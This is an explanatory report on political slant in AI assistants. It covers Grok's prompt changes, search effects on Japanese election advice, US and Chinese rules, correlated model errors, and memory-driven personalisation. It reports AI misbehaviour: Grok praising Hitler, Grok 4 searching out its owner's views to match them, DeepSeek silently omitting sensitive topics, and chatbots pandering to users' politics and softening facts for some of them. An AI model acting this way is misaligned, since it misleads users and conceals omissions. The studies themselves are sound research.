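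So at that time, much of what set Grok apart came from a few sentences of instructions. But they did not give xAI precise control. An instruction to be politically incorrect does not specify a position on issues such as abortion, and Grok's answers on social issues moved away from what its owner seemed to want.

On July 8, Grok also posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. It is less certain that the published instructions caused this. xAI attributed the posts to an update in other code that fed into the assistant, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI quoted an instruction about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, but the software developer Simon Willison could not find it in the company's published prompt history. Outsiders who rely on published prompts may therefore miss instructions that affect how a model behaves.

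A model does not automatically reflect its owner's politics. Before the July changes, Grok's answers contradicted Musk on immigration and diversity programmes and described Democrats as better for the economy, according to The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be 'truth-seeking'*. Gab set out to build a right-wing assistant, Arya, but half of its answers in the Washington Post's test argued only for the left. Even allowing for the test's flaws, Gab is unlikely to have wanted that result. The habits a model acquires in training are apparently hard to override completely.

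### Sources fetched while answering

A model can bring its owner's views into its answers through search, even without being instructed to. In July 2025, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could match the company's views (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the system prompt to stop this.

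More often, search affects answers because only some publishers let AI companies read their pages. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this during Japan's lower house election in February 2026. They wrote 36,300 prompts from invented voters, who gave their sex, region and usually a position on one issue. Five models searched the web and then recommended one of eleven parties. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, also searched posts on X, Musk's social network.

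Voters with left-leaning positions often got the Japanese Communist Party, even though at least one other party held the same view on every issue where the Communists leaned left. These are approximate shares of Communist recommendations, calculated from the regression results:

| Voter's position | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web search | Grok, web and X search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | 73% | 39% | 99% | 98% |
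| Replace nuclear power | 35% | 33% | 92% | 67% |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 55% | 45% | 30% | 46% |
| Cooperate with China | 68% | 43% | 1% | 1% |

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which websites the models could access. Japan's major newspapers block the programs AI companies use to collect pages, while the Communist Party leaves its website, including its newspaper Akahata, open to them. The party's site was among the most cited sources, and models often classified its pages as news. The recommendations on China did not match the party's platform, since the Communists had answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether they favoured closer relations.

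Their own further tests suggest this explanation is incomplete. With web search switched off, left-leaning positions still led models to recommend the Communists. These positions raised the party's share by 60 percentage points for GPT-5.4, compared with 56 with search, and by 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 43 with search. The effect was substantially weaker without search in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok's results also don't fit the explanation well. With web search alone, its most common sources were national newspapers, yet it recommended the Communists to almost every voter who wanted to keep the constitution. A model may also cite a party's website because it was already going to recommend that party. The link between left-wing views and the Communists seems to be largely present in the trained models. Open party pages could still be responsible if they were in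 the training text, but nobody has tested that.

Comparing Grok's two versions isolates the effect of search much better, because the model is the same and only the sources and the instruction to search them differ. Adding X changed no party's overall share of recommendations by more than two points, but there were large changes in opposite directions within some groups of voters. The Communist share fell from 92% to 67% among voters who opposed nuclear power and rose from 30% to 46% among those who favoured separate surnames. Each figure rests on about 300 answers, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, the recommendations moved slightly toward smaller left-wing parties, contrary to what Americans who think of X as a right-wing platform would expect.

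Web search can also determine whether a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to recommend a party in 96 of 100 cases without search, but with search it usually answered voters who stated a position.

### Government rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. It covers only government purchases, so a company could supply agencies with a separate version and leave its public assistant unchanged.

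There is no good evidence yet that the order changed any model's answers. The Grok changes described above all came before it. Miyazaki and Hall note that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly committed to political neutrality. Both companies published these commitments in the months after the order, but an earlier order, from January 2025, had already called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and both companies had commercial reasons to reassure conservative customers. Most models still leaned left in tests during 2026, which at least rules out a dramatic effect on the versions tested.

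China regulates what AI services tell the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity. Under a February 2024 technical standard for checking compliance, developers keep a bank of questions the model should decline and confirm that it declines at least 95% of them. They must also confirm that it declines no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer, and they must reject sources of training text in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

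DeepSeek's behaviour looks like the result of such rules. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports that when DeepSeek was asked to rate Xi, the reasoning it displayed before answering routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. The answers did not mention these topics, so a user who read only the answers would not have known anything was missing. DeepSeek also suppressed false claims that attacked Xi, but it did the same for false claims about Macron, so part of this may be a general filter against attacks on political leaders.

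Chinese models are subject to the same government's rules, but they are much alike only in some tests. Gorovaia and colleagues found that the four Chinese models in their recipe experiment behaved more like one another than the American models did, although GPT-5 was closer to the Chinese group than to the American one. In Bladon and Bent's test, however, four Chinese companies produced one strongly pro-China model, two near neutral and one that leaned slightly against China. Buyl and colleagues found Alibaba's model friendlier to the West than Baidu's, but Alibaba's smaller model was the most pro-China in Bladon and Bent's later test.

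These results are compatible if the rules control answers on a short list of sensitive topics and leave companies considerable freedom elsewhere. The law's effect is still hard to separate from the effects of a company's own choices and the Chinese-language text in a model's training data, because all three shift answers in the same direction. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, not to copies of open models run abroad. Asking a public service and a copy of its model run abroad the same sensitive questions would show how much controls added to the service change the answers, but not how much the rules had already shaped the model's training.

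## When several models agree, how much does that prove?

Someone who gets the same answer from five AI assistants will probably trust it more than an answer from just one. The classic argument for doing so is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that judges choose between two answers, are all equally accurate, are each right more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as more judges join.

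Suppose five judges are each independently right 80% of the time. All five are right in 33% of cases, exactly four in 41% and exactly three in 20%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. All five are wrong in only about 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵). Since they are all right far more often than they are all wrong, a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time.

AI models that learned from much of the same text are unlikely to make mistakes independently. Suppose the five judges all give the same answer on 30% of questions, that this shared answer is right 80% of the time, and that they judge independently on the rest. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right only 89% of the time. Adding judges cannot bring the majority's error rate below 6%, because the shared answer is wrong on a fifth of that 30%. *Don't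 Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a more general version of this limit for groups of language models.

A common way to summarise the loss is the *effective number* of independent sources:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 when one judge's mistake gives no information about another's and 1 when the judges always err together. The formula is based on how much the share of correct judges varies from question to question. For independent judges with accuracy p, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/N. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance.

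In the example, r is 0.3, so five judges are equivalent to 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.3, independent judges. A thousand would be equivalent to about 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be, because judges can share errors in different ways. If the same correlation of 0.3 arose because questions varied smoothly in difficulty (following a Beta distribution), the majority would be right 85% of the time and a unanimous verdict 96%.

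### How often models make the same mistake

The largest collection of evidence comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, using only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, whose questions have four options, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

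More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that the questions good models still miss have an especially tempting wrong option. Another is that the answer key is sometimes wrong, so good models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. A few pairs were so alike that the models may be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

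Most of those models are now old, but newer results look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but no one could tell from the vote which one.

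*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation r directly, to test whether AI agents that bet against one another pool information as human traders do. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. By the formula, ten agents running one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten from different families to about 2.2. Using models from different companies helps, but far less than the number of models suggests. The four models were small and open, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised both correlations.

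They also compared models before and after preference optimisation, a form of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In one model family, this training raised the correlation between runs of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is evidence that post-training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, but it does not establish that it makes different companies' models more alike.

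*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar average error correlation, 0.39, among nine larger models from seven companies, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Kohli gave the models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

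Pairs of models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same company (0.39 versus about 0.44). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would be worth between four and six independent votes, about twice as many as the models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure, which needs more careful interpretation. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 events, and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and calls the three models in effect a single oracle. But forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they share no misconception. Two people who give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on every toss will always make the same error, so their errors have a correlation of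 1, though neither could have done better. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted, and the human figure comes from other research.

### Frequent disagreement does not mean independent errors

Models share many mistakes, but they also disagree often. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on two difficult multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which tests expert-level science. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions.

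This is compatible with the results on shared errors. The table shows two hypothetical models that each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. It compares independent errors with a case where both miss 20 of the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of them, the rate Kim and colleagues found.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 60 |
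| One right, one wrong | 42 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 12 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 8 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 48 | 28 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 83% |

The error correlation in the last column is about 0.5, yet the models still disagree on 28 questions, well within the range that Yang and Wang report. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on 48. So a 28% disagreement rate can look like healthy variety and still reflect shared mistakes. Similarly, pairs of models gave different verdicts on some claims in *Beyond Benchmarks*, but that doesn't make their agreement on the other claims independent confirmation.

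Yang and Wang also give an example in which models differ widely but all seem to err in the same direction. A trial in 30 US primary schools had found that a literacy programme improved children's argumentative writing, with an effect size of 0.44 according to human graders. When Yang and Wang had eight models grade the same essays and repeated the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The choice of model could therefore nearly double the programme's apparent benefit, but all eight estimates were below the human figure. If the human graders were right, averaging the eight models' estimates would not have corrected the error.

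### What agreement should be compared with

Calling errors "shared" implies a comparison with how often models would agree by chance. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this comparison can determine the result. Their paper re-examines data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

If two students sit the same exam in separate rooms and both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, their mistakes will overlap even though neither copied. Kim and colleagues' baseline doesn't account for difficulty. Jo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each answer option a difficulty and each AI model an ability, then measured how much correlation remained. On the four-option leaderboard, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models were slightly less alike than expected. More remained on the other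 leaderboard, where models formed clusters that seemed to match their developers.

That does not settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard and the shared error goes undetected. They show this with OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common. These models looked unrelated when analysed alone, but the correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

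Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed. The nine models' majority vote scored 22 percentage points lower than independent judges with the same error patterns would have, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of that gap. This suggests that much of the overlap in errors is specific to AI models, though a sentence that people find clear may still be hard for a model.

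For someone who gets the same answer from three assistants, how often the assistants share mistakes matters more than why. A shared mistake is just as misleading whether they made it because the question is hard or because they learned it from the same web pages. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next. An expert can correct a misconception that only AI models share, but may also get the answer wrong if the question is hard for everyone.

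### Open-ended answers

For the many requests that have no single correct answer, researchers cannot count shared errors, so they measure how similar the answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

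Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, noting that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than unrelated answers, since they at least share a topic and a format. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

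This removes much, but not all, of the effect. Answers in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the 0.1 to 0.2 range as only a reference for the scale, a partial concession to the objection.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors fall into two groups. A model that read the original answers found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, alongside dozens of rarer images. This hardly makes the models look more varied, and the river still appeared in 81% of new answers from 15 more recent models. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the famous example overstates how alike models usually are.

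Neither paper has a usable human comparison. The river is an old metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. The evidence supports the claim that models often converge on the same idea, but showing that they are less varied than the people who use them would require a reliable human sample.

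Correct answers can also leave out most of the possibilities. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have published about 200 proofs, but the models in their example gave only Euclid's in ten attempts each. The researchers also asked ten models for stories about well-known members of various professions. Combined, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia lists, and the physicist they named most often was Einstein.

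Ten ordinary requests to one model for somebody well known produced only about two to four different names on average. People would probably choose Einstein too, so this narrow range is not in itself a fault. The concern is that a very large number of people receive the same few examples and explanations. Asking for several names at once, or for alternatives in follow-up messages, produced many more. Different models also favoured different names, so a second assistant can give a person a wider range of answers even when the first was right.

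The same narrowness could matter on contested questions. If five assistants all attribute a rise in crime to the same cause, their answers may be accurate but incomplete, and a reader could still not learn about other explanations that researchers take seriously. Agreement on an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is the only good one.

### When agreement should raise confidence

Shared errors weaken agreement as evidence without making it worthless. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 91% of those. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63% of the time. Unanimous answers therefore deserve more trust than split ones, but their 9% error rate is far above the roughly 0.01% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality.

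Agreement among models is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems separately. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, where the answer could be any whole number up to 999, the four never all gave the same wrong answer. They all gave the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time on a set of 500 easier problems, and 3% of the time on multiple-choice science questions. Liu reports 14% for the MMLU-Pro benchmark, but the models' accuracy there was only 46%, which is oddly low for models of this quality, so a grading fault may have inflated the 14%.

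In the earlier table, both models missed 20 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so 83% of their agreed answers were right. If they had given the same wrong answer on only one, 98% would have been right. Asking several assistants when a law took effect is therefore better than asking whether it took effect in 2024, because two models can easily both answer yes by mistake but are less likely to give the same wrong date.

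This protection fails when one wrong answer is more prominent than the right one, as with the outdated deadline that several models gave Arizona voters. Recent changes, viral fakes and popular myths all carry this risk. Also, when several assistants cite the same web page, they count as only one source.

Asking the same assistant again is a weaker check than asking another company's, because repetition mainly shows whether a model is consistent, and its consistent answers can still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 students who had put exam questions to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On GPQA, the full-size model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three quarters of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but no less accurate.

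Agreement cannot show that a position on a question of value is correct. On factual questions, disagreement is often more useful than agreement, because when two assistants contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, however strongly their errors are correlated. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) builds on this by using a second model to flag answers that the first gives confidently but that are likely to be wrong. If the assistants agree and the answer matters, asking a third or fourth adds little. A voter can instead check the deadline on the state's election website, which is unlikely to repeat the models' mistakes.

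## Does one model give everyone the same answer?

Two people can ask ChatGPT the same question and get answers that differ by more than chance would explain, which makes assistants harder to compare. If those differences follow users' politics, a single assistant could move its users' views further apart even if nobody chose it for political reasons.

### How an answer comes to depend on the user

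A model can draw only on its training and the text it receives. Besides the question, that text includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far and often stored notes about the user. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores such notes either when the user asks it to remember something or when it infers that a detail may be useful. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory switched off, models can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and some data about how they use the product.

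The question can also reveal the user's views, and models tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Post-training may encourage it by rewarding answers that people rate highly, since people generally like to hear that they are right. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier exchanges with a user often increase it.

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, measured how much a slanted question can matter. Four models rated the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They did this with no argument in the prompt, with an argument against the statement, and with one in favour. These are the average ratings:

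| Model | Argument against | No argument | Argument in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −1.04 | −0.38 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.53 | +0.39 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | +0.07 | −0.31 | +0.57 |
| Mistral | −0.58 | −0.28 | +0.79 |

Most of the arguments moved the models' answers in the expected direction, but Llama agreed with the statements more after reading arguments against them, and arguments in favour barely affected DeepSeek. Changing an answer after reading an argument isn't necessarily a fault. The prompt demanded the "correct opinion" however controversial the topic, so a model without a firm position had little to base its answer on except the argument.

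### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

The best evidence from real accounts is the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms. Between October 31 and November 3, the Princeton group recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then asked ChatGPT the group's questions through each participant's account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most.

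Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were given all four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which two had used memory. A judge with a left-leaning bias would probably misjudge all four in the same direction, so comparing the answers with each other removes much of that bias.

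The group asked each question twice in each setting, which let them separate the effect of memory from chance. Of the six possible pairs of answers, four contain answers from different settings and two contain answers from the same setting. If answers from different settings differ more on average, the extra difference is the effect of memory.

That extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, which runs from −3 to +3. Memory also moved answers toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers each shift that far in opposite directions, the gap between them grows by less than 0.2 points. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve and the two groups' answers are otherwise alike, a Republican would then get a more pro-Republican answer than a Democrat about 56% of the time, instead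 of 50%.

An average this small can include some large changes. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican whose main concern was the price of medicines, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, so the shift toward the user's party made that answer more balanced. The group chose these cases as illustrations, and some changes of this size would occur by chance.

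Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation. Both came from the half with memory on, which would happen by chance about one time in four. The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasised, and it changed most on questions about news. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in sources or tone overall, though answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

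The results are preliminary, and the group warns that its numbers may change. The evidence that memory changes slant (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's party (p < 0.05). The audit covered one assistant over four days and used single questions instead of long conversations. It also could not detect effects of a user's name or location, because ChatGPT could often see these in both settings.

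A more explicit memory of the user can change which sources a model cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the midterms in 3,000 trials, keeping the search results fixed and changing only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the right. The distrust note also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, although models varied widely.

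Memory is arguably meant to give people the publisher they prefer, but giving someone conspiracy theories because they distrust the media is much harder to defend. The Princeton group found no effect this large in its participants' sources, perhaps because real memories seldom state a political preference so plainly. Hagar also used an open-source agent, and commercial products may handle memories differently.

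### Whole conversations with simulated partisans

A long political argument gives a chatbot more clues about the user than a single question does. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested how ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) and Grok respond to users who argue with them. A DeepSeek model played five users, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. It argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming its ideology, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The simulated user ended a conversation with one code word to signal that it had convinced the chatbot and another to signal that it had given up.

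The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, while the simulated users rarely moved toward the chatbots' views. Many of the opposing users' views were compatible, which makes the figure less alarming. For example, a chatbot could agree with both the populist, who believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal, who believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety.

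Factual questions at the end of each session are a better test, because everyone should get the same answer. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave the centrist and liberal users an unqualified no more than 85% of the time, but gave the populist one only about 60% to 70% of the time, depending on tone. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the populist. In the softer answers, the models typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. A conservative reader would usually still get the right fact, but stated with less certainty.

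On other facts, the user's politics hardly mattered. ChatGPT almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever asked, and its explanations of global warming showed no political pattern. In two of the three tones, Grok's rate of denial on vaccines fell for the populist, but only to about 85% to 90%. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adjust their answers where they can hedge without stating something false. These results fit that explanation, but three questions are too few to establish it.

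Recommendations varied between users much more than factual answers did. Grok suggested conservative authors to the populist more than 90% of the time and to the progressive less than 4% of the time, counting only authors whose politics the researchers could classify. ChatGPT rarely suggested conservative authors, and did so mostly to conservatives. It also recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the progressive about three times as often as to any other user, which looks more like a stereotype than an inference from anything the user had said about food.

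Real users give a chatbot much less information, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling. They also checked 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats with older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary in each conversation from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). For each one-point difference in the user's score, ChatGPT's score differed by about 0.32 points in the same direction. This shows that ChatGPT adopts some of a user's political vocabulary, but repeating a user's term doesn't necessarily change the facts in the answer.

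### Telling the model who is asking

During the 2024 presidential campaign, an MIT-led team tested what happens when users state their identity outright. The team put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*). The prompts came from 573 questions in 22 versions each, some of which began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The models gave 16 million responses in total (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

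Cen and colleagues compared the answers by calculating the *cosine distance* between their embeddings, which is 1 minus their similarity, so 0 means identical. The distance between answers to users with different stated identities averaged around 0.08. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive to identity and OpenAI's GPT-4 generally the least. GPT-4o reacted most strongly to the user's party.

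Some of the 0.08 comes from day-to-day variation rather than identity, because the models' answers to an unchanged prompt varied even with the temperature set to zero. The distance also shows only that two answers differ, not whether either favours a party.

For example, when a self-described Democrat asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first said that Democrats generally want to expand access and affordability. When a self-described Republican asked, it first described Republican priorities, including less government involvement and more consumer choice. Both answers covered similar ground, including the dispute over the Affordable Care Act. Order mattered more than usual because the researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which could remove whatever a model left until last.

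Cen told Kulp that an assistant might do better to start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and add detail as the conversation continues. This would give users with different politics a common starting point, but the assistant could still end up agreeing with each of them later.

### What tests through a developer interface miss

Cen and colleagues used the interface for programmers, as most researchers do. Testing the chatbots themselves would have revealed more about what voters saw, but message limits made 12,000 prompts impractical. The researchers also could not easily remove the influence of past chats, and opening new accounts every day would have cost too much. The programmers' interface lets researchers repeat a question thousands of times under the same conditions, but it leaves out the chatbot's standing instructions, built-in tools, safeguards and memory.

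*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that test scores obtained through the API are an unreliable guide to the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that companies often update models without announcing it, so a result may not stay accurate for long, even if the model's name stays the same.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They then put the same prompts to the same models through the developer interface. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the interface but 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, the models gave all four possible answers across users' accounts.

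Wang and colleagues did not repeat the questions with memory off, so their results do not show how much of the variety comes from memory. They also chose exam questions because the models already answered them inconsistently. Even so, the results show that an answer given very consistently through the developer interface may not be the one most users see.

The Princeton audit suggests that leaving out memory only slightly changes the average result for political slant. The product's instructions and search tools may matter more, as they did for Grok in 2025.

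### Differences between users and differences between models

A few studies allow a direct comparison because they varied both the model and the user or prompt on the same scale.

| Measure | Same model, different user or prompt | Different models, same user or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flat "no" on illegal immigrants voting in 2020 | At least 15 points for ChatGPT, about 10 for Grok | At least 10 points for liberal users, little or none for the populist |
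| Average rating of political statements (−2 to +2) | 0.50 to 1.43, between arguments against and in favour | At most 0.77, with no argument |
| Score on a general knowledge exam | Roughly 4 points across ten simulated users | 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard |

The first row comes from Bisbee and colleagues, the second from Kaur and the third from Wang and colleagues. In all three, changing the user or the prompt mattered about as much as changing the model, or more. But the first two used strong cues, and the averages in the second can hide large differences between models on individual statements. Differences between users and between models can also combine, as they did in the book recommendations. A conservative who switched from ChatGPT to Grok would have seen far more conservative authors, while a progressive would have seen few from either.

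The Princeton group tested only ChatGPT, so its result can't be placed in this table. The Washington Post counted one-sided answers, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations can't be converted into that measure. The Swedish study's scale, from −2 to +2, looks more comparable, but the study measured support for proposals instead of parties. It also averaged the size of differences regardless of direction, so shifts to the left and right could not cancel out.

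The MIT team's 0.08 has a similar problem. The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* imply distances of 0.18 to 0.29 between different models, two to four times as large. But that study used different requests and allowed more randomness in the answers, and either could explain much of the gap.

How much a model's answer varies with the user seems to depend mostly on how clearly the user's views reach the model. Arguing a partisan case at length may change an assistant's answer as much as switching to another assistant would. The Princeton audit suggests that when someone asks a neutral question in an ordinary account, memory adds only a small slant on average.

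## Which assistant do people choose, and what do they do when two disagree?

Differences between assistants could divide the public through *partisan sorting*, in which people on different political sides come to use different assistants. The clearest evidence comes from the social network X, where users can tag an AI account under a post and ask whether the post is true.

### Fact-checks on X

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X, according to the news site Indicator.

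On X, people who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The politics of X's users as a whole cannot explain this difference, because both groups were using X.

Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both assistants were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. If Republicans chose Grok hoping it would side with them, it often did not.

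The two assistants agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. That is far more than in *Beyond Benchmarks*, where a random pair of models contradicted each other this way on at most about 2% of claims. Lenz had rewritten those claims to remove ambiguity, whereas posts on X come with jokes, pictures and missing context. The models on X were also older, and the posts that led people to ask both assistants may have been unusually disputed.

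Renault and colleagues also compared the assistants with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity (all posts both rated) | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Two human fact-checkers | 64.0% |

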